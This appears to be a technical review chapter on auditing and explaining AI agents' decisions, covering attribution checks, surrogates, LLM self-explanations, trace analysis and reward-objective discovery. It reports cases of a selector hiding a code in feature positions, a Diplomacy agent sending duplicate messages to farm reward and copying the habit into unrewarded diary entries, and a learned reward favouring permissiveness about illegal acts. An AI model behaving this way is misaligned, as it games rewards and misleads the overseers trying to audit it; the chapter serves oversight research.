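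EVAL-X, a proposed check, tests whether the selector encodes decisions in the positions of the features it selects. It trains a separate predictor on random selections, in which each feature has an even chance of appearing. The positions then carry no information, so this predictor has to use the features' values. If it can't reproduce the decisions from the selector's choices, the choices were probably a code. Neither testing on new observations nor retraining a predictor on the selected features can detect such a code, because the selector can apply it to new observations and the retrained predictor can learn it.

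Hase's team object that a separate predictor may not reflect how the original network works. For an agent, one can at least train the predictor on the agent's own actions. But the predictor still can't distinguish features that always agree, and neither can consistent draws.

Keeping the agent fixed and letting it act on the masked picture itself, as some of the methods described earlier do, also rules out a code between two networks. But the agent then has to respond to unfamiliar pictures.

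### Surrogates and groups that are too fine

A surrogate is a model that people can read and that reproduces an agent's behaviour. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) build surrogates for agents that take images as input. They record the agent's actions and its encoder's outputs over 1,000 episodes, then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the pairs of outputs and actions. Each encoder output reduces four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels to 16 numbers.

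They measure fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the agent's action, and they also let the surrogate play in the agent's place. The two measures can disagree. For one agent in LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, the tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression matched only 73.0% of actions and earned 198.4% of the return. (LunarLander already has eight named features, so the encoder plays no part in this result.)

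Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for a surrogate that will replace the agent, but an explanation has to reproduce the agent's mistakes. A surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return represents a better policy than the agent's. Even the tree's 78.0% fidelity is low for an explanation. If its errors were independent, it would match ten of the agent's decisions in a row only about 8% of the time.

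High fidelity can also be uninformative. One of their agents chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded observations of Ms. Pac-Man, so any surrogate could match it perfectly. The researchers set this case aside for that reason. Similarly, if a car brakes in 1% of its decisions, a surrogate that never brakes has a fidelity of 99%.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the full trees earned almost exactly the same return as the two other agents, but the trees printed for people to read stop after three questions. The full trees' fidelity and return therefore don't apply to the printed ones. The printed trees are also hard to interpret, because a question such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81 refers to an encoder-generated number with no predefined meaning.

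One advantage of the short trees is that a leaf, the end point of a series of questions, can cover many observations. In one short tree, a single leaf covers 76,141 observations, and the agent took the same action in 99.7% of them. A full tree can keep splitting until a leaf covers only one observation. The tree then perfectly reproduces the data it was built from, even if the agent chose its actions at random.

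Policy graphs with many statements have the same weakness. The table shows how consistent a coin-tossing agent would appear if the graph explained each state by its most frequent action:

| Visits to the state | Average share of actions explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 100 | 54% |

The road log for the junction agent contains five observations of a red light behind a moving car, and the agent went every time. At the usual 95% level, five out of five is still compatible with an agent that goes in only 55% of such cases. If the auditor adds a statement about rain and the five observations split into three and two, the lower limits fall to 37% and 22%. The finer graph therefore gives more detail but supports weaker conclusions. Merging too much can also mislead, since a graph with only the light as a statement hid the agent's fault completely.

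### Whether the number of features is to blame

There is some evidence that the number of features matters much less than the arithmetic of chance matches suggests. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested SHAP and LIME on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 rows each. They used three levels each for the number of features, the strength of the correlation between them, the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interactions. For every dataset, they trained many kinds of model and explained the most accurate one. Because they had written the formula that generated the data, they could check whether the explanation ranked the features correctly and gave the right direction for each effect.

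Correlation between features harmed the explanations most. The number of features had a positive effect of less than 1%, which Wang and colleagues regard as negligible. SHAP and LIME did well on average, but on some datasets SHAP's ranking correlated only about 0.5 with the true ranking.

This is good evidence that adding features does little harm when data is plentiful. The models trained on 4,000 independent rows, and one dataset described in detail has 20 features. The formula for chance matches also predicts no accidental perfect matches with so many independent decisions. An auditor with 7,056 pixels and three examples of emergency braking has far more features than examples, so the result may not apply.

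The experiment also varied the number of features and their correlation separately, but dividing an image into smaller pixels increases both. If one pixel covering a traffic light is split into a hundred, the new pixels will be almost perfectly correlated. The finding about correlation is therefore a reason to worry about fine detail in images.

Another difference is that Wang's team compared explanations with the process that generated the data, not with the model. An explanation that correctly reports a model's reliance on a proxy would count as a failure in their test, even though someone auditing an agent wants that report. The study involved no agents or sequences of actions, so it doesn't directly measure how often explanations of agents are wrong.

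### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give different scores without either being overfitted. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreements to how each method treats interactions and dependence between features. It assumes that the methods measure the same quantity, which rules out comparing a score for a single prediction with one for overall accuracy.

Their example is a model with the output 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄. X₁ averages 0, X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ tends to be high when X₃ is 1. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are both 1. Three methods then give X₁ different scores, each correct for what that method measures. A method that reveals X₁ while everything else is unknown gives it 0, because X₂ is as likely to reverse the effect of X₁ as not. A method that removes X₁ while everything else is known gives it 3. The Shapley value splits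 the interaction equally between X₁ and X₂, so it gives X₁ 1.5.

Dependence between features changes the score of X₄. When X₄ is 1, revealing it alone gives it a score of 2 with overall draws. With consistent draws, the score is about 2.76 because it also includes what X₄ reveals about X₃. The two kinds of draw gave different results for the junction agent for the same reason.

GRANITE divides the observations into regions where the methods agree. For example, wherever X₂ is 1, the effect of X₁ is 3X₁ and every method gives the same score. The same approach works for groups of features.

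However, agreement within a region can be trivial. If a region contains only the green lights from the junction agent's training, the car ahead always moves, so neither feature varies and both kinds of draw give both features a score of 0. The methods agree, but this doesn't show whether the agent responds to the light or the car. Adding regions also leaves fewer observations in each, which creates the same problem as an overly fine policy graph. Herbinger and colleagues also want few regions, though mainly to keep the explanation readable.

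### Checks, in order

It makes sense to start with checks that need only a record of decisions and leave those that need a simulator or test track until last.

A first test for overfitting is to fit the explanation to some episodes and measure how well it accounts for the agent's actions in others. Each episode has to stay whole, because a frame held out from the middle of an episode is nearly identical to its neighbours. An overfitted explanation matches the episodes it was fitted to but does little better on the others than always naming the most common action. Testing on ten new independent decisions would reduce the 47 accidental pairs of pixels to about 0.05. The comparison should be separate for each action, since a failure on rare braking decisions would barely affect the overall figure.

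The explanation method can be rerun on the same agent with a second random seed. If it then lists different features and fits the decisions equally well, the data doesn't determine the list. If the two lists overlap, the number of candidate features affects how much of that overlap could be chance. Two random lists of five from 20 features share 1.25 features on average, while two random lists of five pixels from 7,056 almost never share any.

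A developer can also train a second agent and compare its explanation with the first agent's. For each dataset, Wang's team compared ten models whose accuracies differed by at most 3 percentage points. In one dataset, a feature ranked first for one model and eleventh of 20 for another. Across datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.792 with how well SHAP recovered the true ranking, while agreement between their predictions correlated at only 0.088. With agents, different rankings may reflect a real difference between the two agents, as with the maze agents that preferred colour or shape depending on the seed.

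The third check shuffles the recorded actions so that they no longer belong to their observations, then repeats the entire procedure. The explanation should now fit poorly. If it fits about as well as before, the method finds explanations even when the actions are unrelated to the observations. A search through all pairs of pixels would fail this check, because it would again find about 47 perfect rules for 20 shuffled decisions. Shuffling actions individually breaks up the long runs in which an agent repeats itself, which makes the check too easy to pass. Pairing the actions of one episode with the observations of another avoids this problem. A method that queries the agent directly has no recorded actions to shuffle, but one can apply it to an untrained network instead. Jethani's team cite earlier research in which explanations of networks with random weights still looked acceptable.

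The next step is to merge the features into coarser groups and score them again. An 84-by-84 picture can be divided into 49 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, or into objects if a program can find them. If a pixel scored high but withholding its whole patch changes nothing, the pixel's score was probably noise or the agent's response to an unnatural picture, although effects within a patch can occasionally cancel out. The pixel-level explanation also fails if a patch matters but none of its pixels scored high, which can happen because neighbouring pixels can substitute for one another.

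The last check is to change the named feature in the environment and see whether the agent's action changes too. Of the five checks, only this one can separate features that always agreed in the data. Suppose an explanation of the junction agent names the light. It will fit every held-out training episode and fail on shuffled actions, as it should. A method that always prefers the first of two equal features will name the light again with a second seed, and with only two features, there is nothing useful to merge. But when the tester sets the light to red while the car ahead keeps moving, the agent drives into the junction, which shows that the explanation named the wrong feature.

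## Agents built on language models

The agents discussed so far received observations with a fixed shape, such as two features at the junction or 7,056 pixels in an Atari game. An agent built on a language model receives text containing the user's request, the output of any tools it has used, and a history of its actions. The text grows with every step, and nobody can list its features in advance. A feature could be a date, a polite phrase or the order of two sentences. In the experiment on needless web searches, the feature that mattered was an index label unrelated to the questions.

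When prompted to explain an action, a language model can also produce a short list of readable features, which other methods need a lot of computation to find. But that list is more output from the same model and may not match what the action depended on.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested such lists at the bank BNY. In one task, a model read a client's profile and picked the best of 13 financial advisors. The researchers made up 100 profiles, each with 18 features such as age, income and financial goals. In the other task, a model rated the risk of a prompt from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each of 100 prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity, personal information and attempts to make a model ignore its rules (jailbreaks). In both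 tasks, the model also named, in order, the three features that had influenced it most.

Models that described advisor features in their own words changed about 93% of the positions in their lists when given the same input again, partly because every paraphrase counted as a change. Requiring them to choose from fixed names cut this to about 24%. The main experiment therefore used fixed names, so it doesn't test the free-form explanations that people usually get from a language model.

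Two scores measure how much a feature f matters to a decision. Let y be the model's original output and M(x) its output for an input x. Then

necessity(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x with f changed) ≠ y]

sufficiency(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x with only f kept) = y]

The sums are over n valid responses, at most three per score, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To change a client feature, Pawar and colleagues replaced it with a very different value, for example moving a low income to the top of the scale. To keep only one feature, they replaced the other 17 with "unknown" but kept the list of advisors. In the risk task, they deleted passages and kept the ordinary request.

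These scores are looser than the definitions used for choosing which features to monitor, because they try one replacement instead of every value in a range. Even so, they can be informative. Suppose the junction agent is a language model that reads "the light is green, the car ahead moves", and that it treats an unknown light as red and an unknown car as standing:

| Policy | Necessity of L and C | Sufficiency of L and C |
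|---|---|---|
| Reads L only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Reads C only | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Goes only if the light is green and the car moves | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Goes if the light is green or the car moves | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Together, the two scores distinguish all four policies, including the "and" and "or" policies, which have identical Shapley values. If the agent that reads only C gave the light as its reason, that explanation would be inconsistent with both scores.

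### Named features and measured influence

Pawar and colleagues report averages over eight models, but only five are distinct because they count GPT-5.4 four times, once for each level of reasoning effort. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Measure | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
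| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order would give an average correlation of 0, and a perfect order would give 1. With three features and no ties, swapping two adjacent features in a perfect order lowers the correlation to 0.5, and most of these averages are lower still. The correlations behind the averages also vary widely between models. In the risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Haiku 4.5.

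The omission rates need careful interpretation because a client profile has 15 unnamed features, while a prompt usually has at most one unnamed risk. The advisor task therefore offers far more chances to find an unnamed feature that is stronger than a named one. Noise can also make an unnamed feature appear stronger. If all 18 features truly had a necessity of 0.5 and the three trials varied independently, the best of the 15 unnamed features would score higher than the worst of the three named ones in about 98% of responses. The actual noise was probably much smaller, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable. Even so, the 57.6% omission rate doesn't mean that the named features were poor choices.

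Another comparison is more favourable to the models. In the advisor task, the three named features had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed features, even though picking the unnamed ones by score gave them an advantage. The lists are therefore informative, but an operator who monitored only the named features would often miss an equally important one.

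In the risk task, jailbreak attempts appeared in the models' explanations more often than any other category when a prompt contained them. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice both scored higher on necessity and sufficiency. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations may emphasise the category that seems most critical rather than the one that most affects the rating. Counting the reasons given in the explanations would mislead a reviewer about what affects the ratings most.

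More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to name, but not consistently to put them in order:

| Reasoning effort | Stronger feature unnamed, advisor choice (sufficiency) | Stronger feature unnamed, prompt risk (sufficiency) | Correlation of order with necessity, advisor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 |

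The scores depend on how one changes a feature. In a separate check on two models, the researchers replaced a risky passage with another from the same category. The rating still changed in about 31% of trials, and the rank of the named feature made little difference. Some of the measured necessity therefore reflects wording rather than the kind of risk. The scoring also treats a one-point change in the rating the same as a four-point change.

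The inputs were synthetic, and the bank can't release them. The study covers only single decisions made without tools or history, and it doesn't judge whether those decisions were good. Age was prominent both among the features that models named and among those that affected their choice of advisor, so their explanations were accurate about age. Someone still has to decide whether age should matter and record that in a required profile.

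### Attribution and traces

In *From Features to Actions* (February 2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues argue that explanations of an agent should cover its trajectory, the whole sequence of its states, actions and observations, rather than a single decision. An agent's success depends on the trajectory, and a small early error can ruin everything that follows. They compare feature attribution (scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME) with explanations based on traces (logs of what an agent did).

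One paper tested attribution on two simple classifiers trained to tell whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. To measure how stable the explanations were, though not whether they were correct, it compared the rankings of important words before and after small changes to the text. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network.

For traces, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called TAU-bench and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. The agents ran on o4-mini and GPT-4.1, two models from 2025. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six kinds of fault it contained. Chaduvula and colleagues then compared how often each fault occurred in failed and successful runs, and how often runs succeeded with and without it. The airline results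 were:

| Fault in the trace | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Success rate with the fault | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Strayed from the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52% | 72% |
| Strayed from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50% | 64.3% |
| Failed to notice or recover from an error | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
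| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Called a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70% | 56.7% |

Losing track of the state, for instance by working from an outdated booking, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded about half as often as runs without it. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, possibly because those agents attempted more complex actions and recovered from their mistakes.

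The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. Chaduvula and colleagues report 28 successes and 22 failures, but their percentages fit 31 and 19, so they seem to have classified some runs differently in the two calculations. With 31 and 19, a difference as large as the one they found for losing track would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the six faults were independent, at least one would show such a difference by chance about 15% of the time.

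On AssistantBench, 48.4% of failed runs and no successful runs involved a wrong choice of tool, which Chaduvula and colleagues describe as a decisive kind of failure. But only two runs succeeded, so even if the choice of tool had nothing to do with success, there would be a 29% chance that neither contained the fault.

To compare the approaches directly, they trained a logistic regression to predict success in the airline tasks from the six faults, then applied SHAP to it. Straying from the user's goal ranked highest (0.473), followed by losing track of the state (0.422) and incorrect tool calls (0.415). They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to matter across many runs but can't locate the failure in any single run.

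That conclusion follows largely from the set-up, which had already reduced each run to six yes/no answers with no record of when anything happened. No method could have recovered the failing step from those answers. Applying SHAP or LIME to an agent's individual decisions would have been a fairer test. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that such scores can be informative if they come with the available actions, the agent's state and a way to combine the steps.

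Each of the six faults is a yes/no feature of a whole run, and the list can leave things out, just as the hand-picked statements in a policy graph can.

### Features from a training run

A program can look for features that nobody listed if it has a long enough record of behaviour. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play the game and recorded 6,400 games from two training runs. The agent improved in only one of the runs.

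Yan and colleagues' main tool was a sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a text, it represents each piece as a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns this into a much longer list, z = max(0, Wx + b), where training sets W and b so that z is mostly zeros but still contains enough information to reconstruct x. Each entry of z is a feature, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as royal titles. Yan and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with about 262,000 features, built for Gemma 3, a different model from the agent's. The features therefore describe the agent's text as Gemma 3 represents it, not the agent's internal calculations.

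To choose features, the researchers first measured how strongly each feature's activity in the agent's own output correlated with the training step. A language model then described the most strongly correlated features and rated how much each revealed about the agent's behaviour. The researchers dropped those rated below 3 out of 5. Finally, the language model grouped similar features, combining references to Napoleon, empires and royal titles into the single hypothesis that the agent increasingly plays an emperor. For comparison, other language models summarised the games and proposed hypotheses directly from the summaries.

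To validate the hypotheses, three language models predicted which of two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, came later. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their predictions. Of the hypotheses from grouped features, 90% passed, compared with 45% of those from single features and 21% of those from summaries.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a hypothesis predicted that a behaviour would increase, the late passage came from a place where the feature was active. A judge only had to spot the behaviour, so even a false hypothesis could have passed. Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both passages at random, and the average improvement was about the same, roughly 8 percentage points for hypotheses from both features and summaries. That is reassuring, but much smaller than the improvements of up to 53 points that they report for the best grouped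 features.

People's opinions of the hypotheses were a poor guide to their usefulness. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 90% of the summary hypotheses as helpful, 85% of the grouped features and 63% of the single features. In a second study, 32 people tried the guessing task. Without a hypothesis they were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance:

| Source of the hypotheses | Number tested | Improved people's guesses | Made them worse |
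|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Summaries | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The effects ranged from a 52-point improvement to a 48-point decline. With only 277 responses in total, the figure for any one hypothesis is very imprecise. Yan and colleagues suspect that the short passages hurt the summary hypotheses most, because a behaviour such as taking more risks may be visible only over a whole game.

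They also added ten of the discovered behaviours to the instructions of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or 14.2%. They describe ten games with the extra instructions and ten without, but the p-value they report, 0.006, would be right for twenty games of each kind. With ten, it would be slightly above 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than it appears.

The most useful discovery for alignment was that a habit had apparently spread from a rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases, and one feature showed that it had learned to send duplicates. The researchers then found that it had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Someone checking only for ways to earn extra reward would not have looked at the diary.

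Another feature tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The good run and the bad run diverged on this feature at step 6 and on reward only at step 9, so the feature gave an early warning. But two runs are too few to show how often such a warning would be false.

### Naming the objectives in a learned reward

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from the learned reward used to train a language model instead of from the model's behaviour. Their method, Obj-Disco, approximates the reward R for a response y to a prompt x as a weighted sum of a few objectives written in plain language:

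R(x, y) ≈ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)

Each r is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives the response for one objective, such as "increase response length". The method adds one objective at a time. To choose each one, it finds prompts where the current sum predicts the reward badly and shows a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training. The model proposes new objectives, and the method adds the one that most reduces the error.

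The chosen objective must pass two checks. First, several other language models must give similar scores when they apply its description, which is meant to show that people could understand it too. Second, its average score must follow a simple trend during training, such as steady growth. To avoid overfitting, Chen and colleagues fit the weights on early versions of the model and measure the error on later ones.

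They then trained new models on the discovered objectives and measured how much of the original reward these models earned:

fit = original reward earned by the model trained on the discovered objectives ÷ original reward earned by the model trained on the original reward

The fit was above 90% in every setting, and two simpler methods did not consistently reach that level. But the fit is a ratio that doesn't subtract a model's score before training. If an untrained model scored 0.70 and the trained one 0.80, a model that had learned nothing would have a fit of 87.5%. A high fit also doesn't rule out that a discovered objective is only a proxy.

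In one experiment, the reward came from a public model meant to favour helpful conversation. Obj-Disco found weights of 0.35 for specific and clear advice, 0.27 for longer responses, and 0.08 for being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A developer can compare these weights directly with the intended objective, which should give no weight to such permissiveness.

Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, as judged by a language model. Searching without the step-by-step error correction did so in at most 20.6% of trials, and using a fixed list of 15 objectives written by people did so in 44.1%. A single run of Obj-Disco can therefore easily miss a misaligned objective, but if runs are independent, three of them would find it about 93% of the time. A developer would also need to know how often Obj-Disco reports a misaligned objective when the reward is harmless.

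When people saw example responses that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective, they picked the right objective out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were random. In another study, people saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four responses from other models. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the next most popular model 27.1% of the time. Both results are better than the 25% expected by chance, but most answers in the first study were wrong, and most in the second favoured another model.

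### One decision or the whole run

Feature scores for one step of a long run can explain the agent's action at that step without revealing the earlier mistake that led to it. In a hypothetical example, an airline agent reads at step 3 that a booking is for 14 May but writes "4 May" in its notes, and at step 12 it cancels the wrong flight. Scoring the features at step 12 would correctly show that the date in the notes determined the cancellation. But the cancellation was reasonable given those notes, and the mistake was made at step 3. Someone reading the trace could find it by comparing the notes with the booking.

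Feature scores become useful again once the developer has used the trace to narrow the search to step 3. She can change the date format, or remove another date nearby, and see whether the agent still copies the date wrongly. She can also correct the note and rerun the agent from there. If it cancels the right flight, the note caused the failure. This rerun gives stronger evidence than a correlation between lost state and failed runs.

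Choosing the step first also reduces the number of calls to the model. Scoring 18 features for both necessity and sufficiency takes 108 calls with three trials each. Scoring every step of a 40-step run would take 4,320 calls, even if each step had only 18 features. A single Diplomacy game fills about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, so scoring every part of the text at every step is infeasible.

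Some faults are visible only across several steps. Each duplicate message in Diplomacy might look like ordinary negotiation, and only the repetition shows that the agent is collecting reward. For such faults, Chaduvula and colleagues are right that the trajectory is the better unit of analysis. But their argument is much weaker when one decision carries most of the risk, such as approving a payment, deleting a file or passing a suspicious prompt to a human reviewer. An operator can score the features of those decisions in advance, and test whether the reasons the agent gives match what changes its answer.
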